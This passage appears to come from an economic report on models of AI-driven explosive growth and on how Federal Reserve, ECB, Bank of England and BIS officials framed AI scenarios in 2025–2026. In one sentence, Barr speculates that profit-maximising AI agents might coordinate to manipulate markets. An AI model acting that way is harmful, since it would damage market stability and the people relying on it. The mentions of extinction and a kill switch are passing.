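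Even continuous automation need not speed up growth. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at a constant rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. This happens because automated goods become so cheap that most spending goes to whatever still needs human labour.

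Research has bottlenecks of its own. Aghion and colleagues compare it to fishing. AI may be better at catching fish, but it cannot change "what is in the pond". AI could also weaken the incentive to do research. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit before a rival brings out something better. If AI shortened that period to almost nothing, companies might stop paying for the parts of research that still needed people, and growth could even fall.

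### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs that the American economy was approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year. His data ended around 2015, and he published the final version of the paper in 2021.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the 2017 version found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
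| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital rising | Up, especially in intellectual property | Positive |
| Unmeasured technology gains appearing in other industries | No broad improvement | Negative |

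Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests to see when they would reach the levels at which growth took off in the simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information technology in the capital stock would take more than a century. Trammell and Korinek report that updating the tests to 2025 does not change the conclusions.

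These results are good evidence that no explosion had begun, but weaker evidence about when one might. Nordhaus admits that extending the trends is "clearly a primitive exercise", and it is least reliable when growth is accelerating. In the slow case above, growth rises from 2 to 2.5 percent in the first twenty years. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would take another 700 years to reach 20 percent, but under the equation it takes another 70.

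The tests also mainly check whether machines are replacing workers across the economy. If AI first transformed research inside a few companies, national statistics might give little warning, a point Trammell and Korinek make about self-improving AI. Normal data therefore cannot rule out a sudden explosion in growth, though they are not evidence that one is coming either.

### When the feedback loops combine

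Self-reproducing and self-improving machines would reinforce each other. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more computers, and more computers do more research. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for this loop to produce accelerating growth:

ξ / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

Here α is the weight of machines in production and ξ is their weight in research. If AI does all research and ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and co-authors estimated, growth accelerates once α passes two-thirds, compared with about one-third today. Growth could therefore accelerate while people still do much of the work.

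Aghion and colleagues had already argued that partial automation could lead to infinite output. In an annotated copy of their chapter, Jones acknowledges that the last step of the proof was wrong, credits Trammell with a correction, and links to an "elegant proof" by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The result still holds, but only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower and some tasks always need people, those tasks eventually limit growth.

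In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study several research sectors at once. Discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, as when faster chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

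Feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate can do so together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of research effort yields 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency, which adds the same amount to research effort. The next round yields 0.36 of a doubling, the one after that 0.22, and progress dies away. Now suppose that each doubling of research effort also yields 0.3 of a doubling through better chips and 0.2 through extra funding. The total is 1.1, so each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates.

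Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research but automation in other sectors is only 5 percent, growth in the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. As with the single equation, this does not mean that growth would literally become infinite. The simulation also does not predict when AI will be able to do all software research. But it weakens the claim that growth can explode only after AI has automated nearly the whole economy.

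Forethought, an organisation that researches advanced AI, gives rough odds in *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements about AI progress once AI does the research, and economic growth could still lag behind.

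The software feedback loop may be the fastest because it doesn't require building factories, but it still needs outside inputs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that shortages of training data and of computing power for experiments may slow it. Trammell and Korinek add that some knowledge comes only from using technology in the real economy, so even a vast number of genius-level AIs might have to wait for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which higher output pays for more computers and data collection.

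Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This is compatible with the steady growth Aghion and colleagues found. The results differ largely because AI in the Aghion model automates only a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finishes. Aghion and colleagues took that pace as given because they thought economists did not yet know enough to model it.

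## Transformative AI in Federal Reserve speeches and staff scenarios

Michael Barr (2025) presented two "hypothetical scenarios" for AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, four months before the Dallas Fed published its chart. He stressed that they were not predictions. He described an economy in which AI directs scientific research, the condition on which many models of explosive growth depend. Barr was then vice chair for supervision, the governor who leads the Fed's oversight of banks, and said in a footnote that the views were his own. Less than two years later, the Board's staff were using models to build AI scenarios, and the chairman was describing those scenarios in public.

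### Barr's two hypothetical cases

In Barr's incremental case, generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) helps people do their existing work better. Customer-service staff and programmers get more done, hospitals spend less time on administration, and manufacturers spot supply problems earlier. Productivity rises and the economy grows faster. But Barr said share prices could still fall if investors had paid for breakthroughs and got steady improvement instead. He recalled that bankruptcies and a recession followed the productivity surge of the late 1990s.

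In the transformative case, AI goes beyond analysing scientists' data and, in a sense, "becomes the scientist". AI finds treatments for diseases that doctors now consider incurable, robotic factories make goods with atomic precision, and new materials repair themselves. AI also speeds up work on fusion power and quantum computers, and so "improves its own energy sources and computing capabilities".

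That last step is the feedback loop from the growth models. Barr described one round of the loop but did not discuss whether each round would be bigger than the last, and he gave no growth rate. The incremental case is the only one in which he said outright that the economy would grow faster. In the transformative case, he said, people would have to "fundamentally reimagine how the economy is structured".

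Barr's use of "transformative" is still closer to the strict sense than most central bankers'. His scenario includes cures for incurable diseases, fusion power and a radical change in the nature of work, which could plausibly add up to something like the industrial revolution. He admitted that this scenario was much more speculative, but thought it worth considering even if only one of its breakthroughs arrived. That is a good reason to study the breakthroughs one at a time, but we can infer little from it about explosive growth, which no single breakthrough would sustain.

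Barr was more specific about finance. Banks and brokers exist partly because savers and borrowers cannot easily find and assess each other. Barr imagined AI connecting them through "near-frictionless" channels. Households, businesses and AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) would trade with one another, which could require "a new set of institutions, markets, and products". He did not say what these would be. But an agent that rents computing power for its owner, for example, would need a way to pay, and the seller would need to know whom to sue if it isn't paid.

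Barr warned that the same technology could make markets less stable. Agents told to maximise profit might all make the same trades, or end up coordinating to manipulate markets, feeding bubbles and crashes. Competition from lightly regulated firms could also push banks to adopt AI faster than was safe. Beyond finance, he wanted governments, companies and researchers to work together to stop anyone weaponising AI "in catastrophic ways". His concern there was human misuse rather than AI turning on people, and it was the closest he came to the Dallas Fed's extinction line.

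### The "jobless boom"

Barr applied his scenarios to the labour market in a speech in Reykjavik in May 2025. He revised them in February 2026 in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), a speech to business economists in New York. The three revised scenarios were gradual adoption, a "jobless boom", and AI that stalls.

Under gradual adoption, AI spreads as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. Such technologies reach most industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Productivity grows as fast as it did in the late 1990s and early 2000s, or somewhat faster. Some occupations disappear and unemployment may rise for a while, but many workers retrain, and real wages go up.

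In the jobless boom, AI's capabilities grow exponentially and firms adopt it extremely fast. Agents take over professional and service work, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. Start-ups built around AI drive out firms that cannot adapt, and layoffs soar. Over time people leave the workforce, because a large share of the population is "essentially unemployable". The remaining jobs are mostly in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in roles where customers prefer a human. Barr said society would have to redesign its safety net to share the gains from "unprecedented economic growth" beyond "a small group of capital holders and AI superstars".

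Barr gives no growth rate for this scenario beyond the word "unprecedented," which could describe either 10 or 30 percent a year. That is precise enough for a discussion of the safety net, since the problem of sharing the gains exists at either rate, but too vague for working out an interest rate.

AI progress could stall because of a shortage of training data, electricity or money. AI might still become as common as email or search engines, but its boost to productivity would be modest and fade. The main risk would then be to lenders rather than workers. Barr cited an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. He compared this risk to the railway failures of the early 1890s, which weakened American banks before the Panic of 1893, and to the telecommunications companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable around 2000 and then defaulted on their bonds.

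Barr judged that research so far best fitted gradual adoption but did not rule out the extremes. In December 2025, 17 percent of American businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Economists using payroll records had found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development, compared with young workers in other jobs, but no substantial effect on total employment. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* reports the speech together with a survey of 6,000 managers in four countries. More than 90 percent of the managers reported no effect on employment, and on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That is slightly more than the boost on the Dallas Fed's modest path.

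This evidence covers only the AI systems of 2025 and how firms used them. It is also little help in distinguishing gradual adoption from the jobless boom, because the two would look alike at first. Even Barr's "exponential" scenario would begin with a few affected occupations and small changes in economy-wide totals.

In this speech, Barr cited the Dallas Fed's article as an example of predictions that "range from the utopian to the apocalyptic". His own scenarios include neither an end to scarcity nor extinction. In a footnote, he allowed that AI might only keep productivity growth at its usual pace, the scenario shown by Wynne and Derr's orange line.

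As with the Dallas Fed's chart, the most extreme case attracted the most attention. In *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*, a *Fortune* report, Gioino (2026) calls the jobless boom "a bit of a doomsday scenario", and the headline refers to "a giant population of 'unemployable' workers". Barr's base case was a painful but fairly short disruption, followed by new jobs and higher real wages.

### The task force and its critics

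Kevin Warsh became chairman in May 2026 and announced five task forces on 17 June, after his first FOMC meeting. One is the Productivity and Jobs Task Force, and the other four deal with the Fed's communications, balance sheet, data sources and understanding of inflation. At his press conference that day, as quoted in American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*, Warsh described "a race between supply and demand" and left the task forces to consider what it meant for policy.

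According to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), the group will assess the economic effects of new general-purpose technologies, including AI, "to inform the Federal Reserve's policy judgments". It reports to the FOMC and has no power over interest rates. Fed staff support its work.

Warsh named three leaders on 9 July:

- Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz
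- Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic
- Asha Sharma, an executive vice president of Microsoft and head of its Xbox business

Jones, who advises the Fed, wrote with Aghion about the conditions under which output would become infinite, so he knows the theory of explosive growth as well as almost anyone.

All three leaders also have financial ties to the AI industry. Senator Raphael Warnock raised this at a Banking Committee hearing on 15 July and asked Warsh whether the task force would include anyone with a different view of AI, such as a representative of workers. Warsh replied that one member was an academic. At a press conference two weeks later, he said he had looked for the best experts in the world. He also said he wanted people who "might disagree", so that each group could have its own "family fight".

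Six senators, including Warnock and Elizabeth Warren, objected to the task force's membership in a letter of 12 August published by Senator Warnock's office (2026). They pointed out that the academic, Jones, was on leave at an AI company. They asked Warsh to add people with no financial ties to the industry who could speak for workers, and to do so before the task force made any recommendations. They argued that workers know first-hand how AI is changing their daily tasks.

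Warsh's defence answers only part of this, because three people can disagree about almost everything and still all gain when AI companies become more valuable. Outsiders do bring knowledge that the Fed lacks, which was the reason Warsh gave the House of Representatives in July, according to the news site FedScoop. But a central bank could hear from AI companies without putting people connected to them in charge of the inquiry. It is less clear which way the ties would bias the findings, because AI companies have reason to promise rapid growth if they want investors and to play down the risk of job losses and catastrophe if they fear regulation.

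### A new factor of production

At that House hearing, Warsh called AI "perhaps the most significant change in our economy in my adult lifetime". AI could fit that description without raising growth much, since even the computer boom had only a modest effect on growth. In August, Warsh (2026) went further in *In Our Time*, a speech to the annual gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He said the world had come to "a hinge point in history" and described AI as "potentially a new factor of production".

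Factors of production are the basic inputs to everything an economy makes, traditionally land, labour and capital. Computers count as capital because firms buy them, they wear out, and they help workers produce more. If AI is just a better kind of computer, economists can add it to the capital stock and keep their models. They would have to model AI separately if it were a new factor, with its own supply, price and share of national income.

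AI companies measure and sell the use of their models in tokens, which are small pieces of text. Warsh asked what tokens would eventually cost, whether the best models would command a premium, and how much of the profit would go to AI labs, chipmakers and energy producers instead of to other businesses and consumers. He also asked whether tokens would be "complementary or competitive to labor". This is close to asking how easily machines can replace workers, and long-run growth in the economic models depends on the answer.

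Warsh said the two leading labs' annual token sales exceeded $100 billion, about six times as much as a year earlier. That is roughly 0.3 percent of American output, which is tiny for a factor of production. Two more years of growth at the same pace would bring sales to about $3.6 trillion, more than a tenth of present output. Sales of a new product rarely keep growing so fast, but the possibility is one reason a central bank might study AI before it is visible in the national accounts.

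He gave no scenarios in August and answered none of his questions. He said the task force's recommendations would come later and would have "no bearing" on current interest-rate decisions.

### The staff scenarios of November 2026

The task force held a one-day conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November. Before the conference, Saphir and Schneider (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Fed’s Warsh to take stock of AI revolution*, that officials expected AI to reshape the economy but that the timetable remained "a wild card". Warsh opened the conference with his fullest account of what AI might do.

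He spoke throughout of "super intelligence", or SI, though in August he had still said "artificial intelligence". After that, President Trump issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to use the new term, according to the Associated Press article *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). AI researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, whereas the Fed now applies the term to any AI, including chatbots that answer customer complaints. A headline about the Fed's "super intelligence scenarios" therefore does not mean that its staff are modelling a technological singularity.

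Warsh did say that AI could "supercharge idea generation", and that growth might then stay "substantially higher than the long-run average". EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) reports that he contrasted AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine because it may speed up or even automate the creation of ideas. He described automated research as leading to higher, steady growth rather than accelerating growth, and he left the scale and timing of the effects open.

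Warsh then turned to the work of the Board's staff, who had begun to apply "stylized, model-based frameworks" to various contingencies, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, a *Fortune* report (Pringle, 2026). A stylised model leaves out most of the economy's detail to show how a few things, such as automation, wages and share prices, affect each other. Warsh outlined three results.

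**Shared gains.** AI raises productivity, and both workers and the owners of capital benefit. Real GDP growth "rises persistently above its long-run average", and the country stays close to full employment.

In the displacement scenario, growth is again above average, but AI replaces some workers instead of helping them. People cannot move into new jobs quickly enough, so unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment.

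In the **disappointment** scenario, investors lower their expectations after heavy investment and large gains in share prices, and the stock market falls. The economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes Warsh as saying that the economy would recover in time, "but without the productivity gains".

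Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and thought the most accurate path would probably be one his staff had not drawn. He also declined to say that a boom had begun. He said productivity growth had been reasonably strong, but it "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside".

The published accounts give no growth rates for the scenarios and do not describe the models behind them. "Persistently above its long-run average" could therefore refer to very different growth rates. Compared with growth of 2.0 percent, policymakers' median longer-run projection, growth of 2.5 percent would make the economy 5 percent larger after ten years, and growth of 25 percent would make it more than seven times as large. Both rates fit Warsh's words, although nothing else in the speech suggests that he meant the higher one.

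Warsh also warned that AI "empowers all, including bad actors", and said the Fed was thinking especially about "critical infrastructures". He did not say which, but the Fed has an obvious interest because it runs some of the systems American banks use to pay each other. None of the three scenarios covers how a successful attack would affect output, credit or prices, even though an attack could do its damage in days while the other risks would take months or years to develop.

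Rugaber notes that Warsh spent more time on AI's dangers than in earlier speeches but did not mention rising prices, which many of his colleagues blame partly on data centre construction. Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, adds that he did not comment on interest rates either. These are large gaps for a central bank, because a growth scenario is useful for monetary policy only if it implies an inflation rate and an interest rate.

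### What the conference heard

Andreessen gave the conference a reason to doubt the extreme cases. He predicted that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic effects, according to the Axios report *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026). Technology and media change quickly and their prices fall, he said, while health care, education and housing change slowly because they "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". If AI cannot transform those slower industries, it will destroy fewer jobs, but growth may not rise much either.

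In this argument, the bottleneck is the law. The argument is serious because spending tends to shift towards whatever stays expensive, and these industries already account for some of Americans' largest bills. But governments can change laws, unlike physical limits, and would have a strong motive to do so if they saw other countries growing at 10 percent a year. The argument is also convenient for an investor in technology companies, who would benefit from looser rules.

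Executives at the conference described large gains from AI. Max Levchin, head of the lending company Affirm, said it had made the company's engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80 percent. The two figures are equivalent, since an engineer who does five times the work costs a fifth as much per feature. A fivefold gain in one task does not necessarily raise a company's output fivefold. In the house-building example, making design work five times as plentiful raises output by only two-thirds.

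Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, offered evidence against Andreessen's division. He said AI tools for transcribing appointments were saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day, in an industry that is supposed to resist change. That would be a very large saving, though these may be the doctors who gained most.

Jones sat in the audience and did not speak. Andreessen explained that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which restricts what people connected to a company can say. As a result, the task force's expert on long-run growth could not discuss the subject at the task force's own conference, a practical problem the senators had not mentioned when they raised their concern. Warsh has asked all five groups for recommendations by the end of 2026 but has said some may be late.

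### How the scenarios compare

The table puts Barr's and Warsh's cases beside the Dallas Fed's chart and the three productivity paths that Paulson described in March 2026.

| Author and date | Cases | Numbers given | Most extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr, February 2025 | Incremental; transformative | None | AI directs research, and people have to rethink how the economy works |
| Wynne and Derr, June 2025 | Trend; modest boost; benign singularity; extinction | 1.9 percent trend and 0.3-point boost; none for the other two | Human extinction |
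| Barr, February 2026 | Gradual adoption; jobless boom; stalled AI | No growth rates | "Unprecedented" growth, with much of the population unemployable |
| Paulson, March 2026 | Gains fade; temporary surge; lasting rise | Productivity growth and neutral rates | Productivity growth "noticeably" above 2¼ percent |
| Warsh and Board staff, November 2026 | Shared gains; displacement; disappointment | None reported | Above-average growth with high unemployment, or a stock market slump |

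The upper end of the scenarios became less extreme as they moved from Governor Barr's speeches to the Board's staff. In Barr's 2025 scenario, AI does scientific research and improves its own computers. In his 2026 scenario of a jobless boom, growth is unprecedented. The staff's best case is growth above the long-run average, which the United States has had in many ordinary decades. The lower end became more detailed over the same period, and both 2026 speeches include a separate scenario for a failed investment boom.

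Barr and the staff also define their scenarios differently. The three that Barr set out in 2026 depend on how capable AI becomes and how fast firms adopt it, whereas the staff's depend on what happens to jobs, profits and share prices. The economics blog Money and Banking gives a reason to prefer the staff's approach. Using a survey of expert forecasts, it finds that disagreement about how AI's capabilities would affect the economy matters about 50 times as much as disagreement about the capabilities themselves. O'Neill and colleagues had earlier attributed much of the spread in published growth estimates to capability. However, they included studies in which AI replaces human labour altogether, while the survey looks only as far as 2030.

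The blog also suggests that the task force should next ask what evidence would distinguish the possible paths and how soon it could arrive. Warsh's scenarios are hard to use this way without numbers. Rising unemployment, for example, would fit both displacement and disappointment, so the Fed would have to look at growth and share prices to tell them apart.

Neither Barr nor Warsh gives an explosive growth rate or a path to extinction, so the Dallas Fed's chart remains the outlier. The researchers who produced it do not vote on interest rates. Voting officials have described AI as a scientist, a factor of production and a hinge of history, but the highest growth figure in any of their scenarios is "noticeably" more than 2¼ percent.

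## How the ECB, the Bank of England and the BIS describe the extreme cases

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has gone further than the Fed by including explosive growth in an economic model. The BIS does research and banking for the central banks that own it, but does not set interest rates. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England, which do, have been more cautious. Senior officials at both said in 2026 that AI could change how innovation works, but they did not extend the idea to explosive growth.

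### The BIS model

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published on 28 June, includes a two-page box on transformative AI. The box starts from the possibility that AI could automate the creation of ideas. It cites Trammell and Korinek for the argument that growth would then accelerate, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti for the argument that hard-to-automate tasks would hold growth back. Economies still depend on such tasks, so the BIS treats accelerating growth as "a possibility rather than a present reality".

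The box adds another possible limit, a shortage of customers. Growth models usually assume that people will buy whatever the economy can produce. But workers spend much of their wages on goods and services, and as AI replaces them, more income goes into building AI instead. Firms that expect their market to shrink may decide that automating the next task won't be profitable. Productivity then stalls even though the technology could go further, which the BIS calls the demand bottleneck.

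In the model, AI can take over a rising share of tasks, and firms invest in automation only when they expect to recover the cost. Households are either workers or owners of capital. The BIS varied how much AI can automate and how much innovation depends on consumer spending, and produced four scenarios.

| Scenario | Output growth | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2 percent a year, the historical trend | Higher than in the last two scenarios |
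| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a constant margin | Higher than in the last two scenarios |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below the historical trend | Falls, but less than with transformative AI |

The BIS gives no growth rate for the transformative case in its text. The accompanying chart runs to 2060, but its growth axis stops at 5 percent, so any part of the path it shows is far below the 20 to 30 percent a year usually taken as the threshold for explosive growth.

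The demand bottleneck is less certain to limit growth than a shortage of energy or land. If the owners of AI keep reinvesting their profits, machines can go on building machines even with few consumers. Governments could also tax the owners and give workers money to spend. The outcome depends on how heavily innovation relies on consumers, which the BIS counts among the "parameters that are uncertain today". Readers cannot easily test other values for these parameters, because the model comes from an unpublished manuscript by the BIS economist Phurich Rungcharoenkitkul.

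Pablo Hernández de Cos (2026), the head of the BIS, later presented three of the scenarios in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech to a financial technology festival in Mumbai in September. He described "self-reinforcing explosive growth as AI autonomously improves itself", which would be outside historical experience. He compared even the bounded boost to the change in trend growth during the industrial revolution. The BIS therefore uses "transformative" more narrowly than the strict sense, which would include a rise in growth that large.

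Hernández de Cos gave no growth rate, date or probability for the explosive case. He placed the demand bottleneck scenario "somewhere in between" the other two, which is misleading about the long run, when it has the lowest growth of the three. After a paragraph on what the scenarios imply for interest rates and inflation, he turned to dangers that have precedents, comparing the AI investment boom to the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom, all of which ended in damaging corrections.

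### Lane's most optimistic scenarios

Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, came close to describing the conditions for explosive growth in a March 2026 speech, *AI and the euro area economy*. He said that steam power, electrification and computers mainly made existing processes faster and cheaper, whereas AI could also make innovation more productive. AI would then change "the rate at which productive capacity grows" as well as its level.

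In the most optimistic scenarios Lane mentioned, AI transforms mental work, robots transform physical work, and computing power generates "the predominant share of total value added". A firm's value added is the value of what it produces minus what it buys from other firms, and the national total is roughly GDP. If computing power accounted for more than half of that total, and other machines and buildings for part of the rest, capital's share could pass two-thirds. In Trammell and Korinek's example, growth starts to accelerate at that threshold if AI also does all the research.

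Lane raised the "weakest link" objection and then turned to the shorter run without giving a growth rate. He reasoned that the long-run impact "will necessarily play out over decades", so the debate would stay unsettled for a long time. That choice is sensible for someone who sets interest rates, which mostly affect inflation over the next few years. But economists disagree about whether the impact must take decades. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth reached a singularity within six years when AI did all software research.

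In a policy note based on the speech, Lane writes that the greatest gains would come if AI boosted "the pace of innovation itself". When he discussed monetary policy in March, he compared a one-time rise in productivity with a permanent rise in its growth rate, which would follow if AI improved innovation. Growth does not keep accelerating in either case. He made the same comparison in *AI and monetary policy* (2026), a speech that a colleague delivered for him in Rome in July. In a footnote to that speech, he refers readers to the BIS report for a "complementary discussion" but does not mention that the report models explosive growth.

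Lane cited Ricardo Caballero of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in describing the most radical outcome in the July speech. Optimism about AI could lead to so much investment that capital becomes abundant and most income goes to the owners of capital. If investors lost confidence before then, their fear of a crash could become self-fulfilling.

### The Bank of England's conference

The Bank of England put "transformative AI" in the title of its flagship monetary policy conference, held on 23 and 24 June. Its Centre for Central Banking Studies organised the event, with Andrew Blake, Angus Foulis, John Power and Jagdish Tripathy as directors. The stated purpose was to consider AI's impact on the economy and "lessons for monetary policymakers" (Bank of England, *Transformative artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026).

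Most of the programme was about nearer and smaller effects. Of the eleven sessions, four covered how firms, countries and workers are adopting AI, two monetary policy, and two new tools for forecasting and handling data. The other three were about long-run change, including Korinek's keynote, to which the Bank of England gave 75 minutes out of about twelve hours.

Jonathan Haskel, who sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee until 2024, told the financial news service MNI that expecting AI to raise productivity by 0.6 percent a year "is really a lot" (*AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*). Yet he also gave a talk on AI as an "innovation in the method of innovation", which sounds like the condition for accelerating growth.

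Other speakers also discussed more familiar outcomes. Ambrogio Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Panel Discussion on Long-term R*, showed three ways AI might affect productivity, the largest being a permanent rise in its growth rate. Leonardo Gambacorta (2026), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of AI across countries*, explained why rich countries were likely to gain more than poorer ones in the near term. Gambacorta works for the BIS, which published its explosive-growth scenario five days later. Both speakers said their views were their own.

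### Korinek's two economies

Korinek, who works at the University of Virginia and at Anthropic's research institute, presented the extreme case to the conference. He began with what limits output in different periods. Before the industrial revolution, land was the limit, while labour was "reproducible" because populations could grow when food was plentiful. In the industrial age, people could build more machines, so labour became the bottleneck. In an age of AI, firms could reproduce both machines and labour, and technological progress would accelerate.

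Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would end the dependable economic patterns known as the "Kaldor facts", which include steady growth and a stable split of income between workers and owners of capital.

Korinek then divided the economy into an "AI economy", which is everything AI produces, and a "human economy", which is everything else, including the chips and electricity that the AI economy buys. He and Patrick McKelvey have tried to measure both.

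The division is useful because a small sector can grow very fast without adding much to total growth. Suppose the AI economy is 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the human economy grows by 2 percent. Total growth is then 3 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the fourth and 24 percent in the sixth. A central bank that watched only GDP would notice little at first. But the AI economy could keep doubling only if the human economy supplied ever more chips and power, or if AI and robots learned to produce them.

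Korinek also listed the signs of a take-off. The first are money, chips, talent and energy flowing into AI, along with rapid advances in what it can do. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows more than fourfold a year and software efficiency 2.5-fold, which together make about a tenfold gain each year. Later signs include rapid progress in other sciences, a collapse in the price of mental work, and robots that copy themselves, with fast economic growth last on the list.

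The first signs are already visible. Hernández de Cos said the five largest technology companies alone were set to invest over a trillion dollars in AI in 2025 and 2026. But he cited that spending as a possible bubble, and a bubble would also draw in money, chips and talent. Later signs would do more to distinguish explosive growth from a bubble. For example, investors' enthusiasm alone could not explain a collapse in the price of mental work.

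Korinek ended with the prospect of a "much more prosperous human economy" if things go well. He said his views did not necessarily represent Anthropic's. They do not represent the Bank of England's either, because inviting him to speak did not commit the Bank to his argument.

### Bailey and earlier technologies

A month earlier, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had compared AI with older inventions in *Can AI make Cutlery?*, a speech to the Cutlers' Company in Sheffield. He thought AI, working with robots, was the most likely next general-purpose technology. He listed the earlier ones as the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, electricity, and information technology with the internet.

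Such technologies have usually taken a long time to raise growth. According to Bailey, steam power made its major contribution eight decades after James Watt's first engine, and electricity meaningfully raised productivity four decades after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York. He expected a much shorter cycle of innovation with AI, but still some delay before it added substantially to growth.

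This comparison largely rules out explosive growth from the start. None of the technologies on the list made a leading economy grow by 20 percent a year, so if AI is similar to them, it won't either. Korinek argues that AI is different because it could replace the people who invent things and run firms.

Bailey's main example fits Korinek's case well. He described how the steelmaker Henry Bessemer went from a first experiment to a plan, checked the plan and put it to work. He said AI that learns by trial and error could get much further through those steps with less time, cost and human intervention. Such a system would do much of an inventor's job. Bailey also wondered whether it would keep to human objectives, but said that was not a question for that evening. In a footnote, he recommends Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about the problem of controlling AI.

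### Sintra and the danger of success

Other Bank of England officials use the same comparison. Sarah Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that AI looked likely to be the next general-purpose technology. She was speaking at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, the day after the BIS published its model.

Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports that AI came up in every discussion at the forum, even those on immigration and climate. Warsh called this "the biggest time of consequence to each of our economies" in a lifetime. Reuters describes the extreme case as the "ultimate risk". If AI meets the most optimistic expectations, machines could replace people in large numbers. Incomes would then fall and the economy would go into recession, which would undermine the case for investing in AI.

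The slump feared at Sintra resembles the demand bottleneck but is more abrupt. In the BIS model, growth rises before it falls below trend. The Sintra account leaves out what happens to the income that workers lose. If machines produce more than the workers they replace, the owners of the machines have more to spend. A recession follows only if the owners don't spend or invest enough of that income. This is possible, especially if the change is quick, but far from certain.

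Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, said AI would affect financial stability whether it "overdelivers" or "underdelivers". Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, pointed out that there had been a dotcom bubble even though the internet turned out better than anyone imagined.

### Where explosive growth appears

Explosive growth came up four times at these three institutions in less than three months. A guest described it at the Bank of England on 23 June, the BIS modelled it in a research box on 28 June, Lane cited the BIS report in a footnote on 6 July, and Hernández de Cos included it in a speech on 10 September. None of these was a policy statement. Hernández de Cos has the most authority of the four sources, but the BIS report states that its views are not necessarily those of its member central banks. The box appears in the BIS chapter *Progress and peril*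 (2026), whose summary lists AI investment among its key takeaways but does not mention explosive growth.

Other central bank models of explosive growth or artificial general intelligence are hard to find. In the keynote, Korinek showed a simple one in which a fast-growing machine economy determines the neutral rate. The slides also cite unfinished notes on monetary policy that he is writing with Mikael Juselius, listed under the Bank of Finland.

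Inviting a guest lets a central bank hear the argument without having to defend it, but it also means that nobody at the bank has to quantify the claim or explain where it fails. Similarly, at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in October, the bullish view came from the policy chief of Anthropic, an AI company. Central Banking's *Georgieva* (2026) contrasts the ambivalence of the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, with this bullishness and with Macklem's "cautious optimism".

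Officials speak more boldly in their own names when the subject is financial stability, partly because they can prepare for a crisis without forecasting one, as they do in a stress test. In September, Bailey called for an AI "kill switch" (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, the ECB's Cornelia Holthausen warned that rapid advances in technology posed multiple risks (Central Banking, 2026, *AI may be going too far, too fast*).

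## Interest rates, inflation and jobs in a transformed economy

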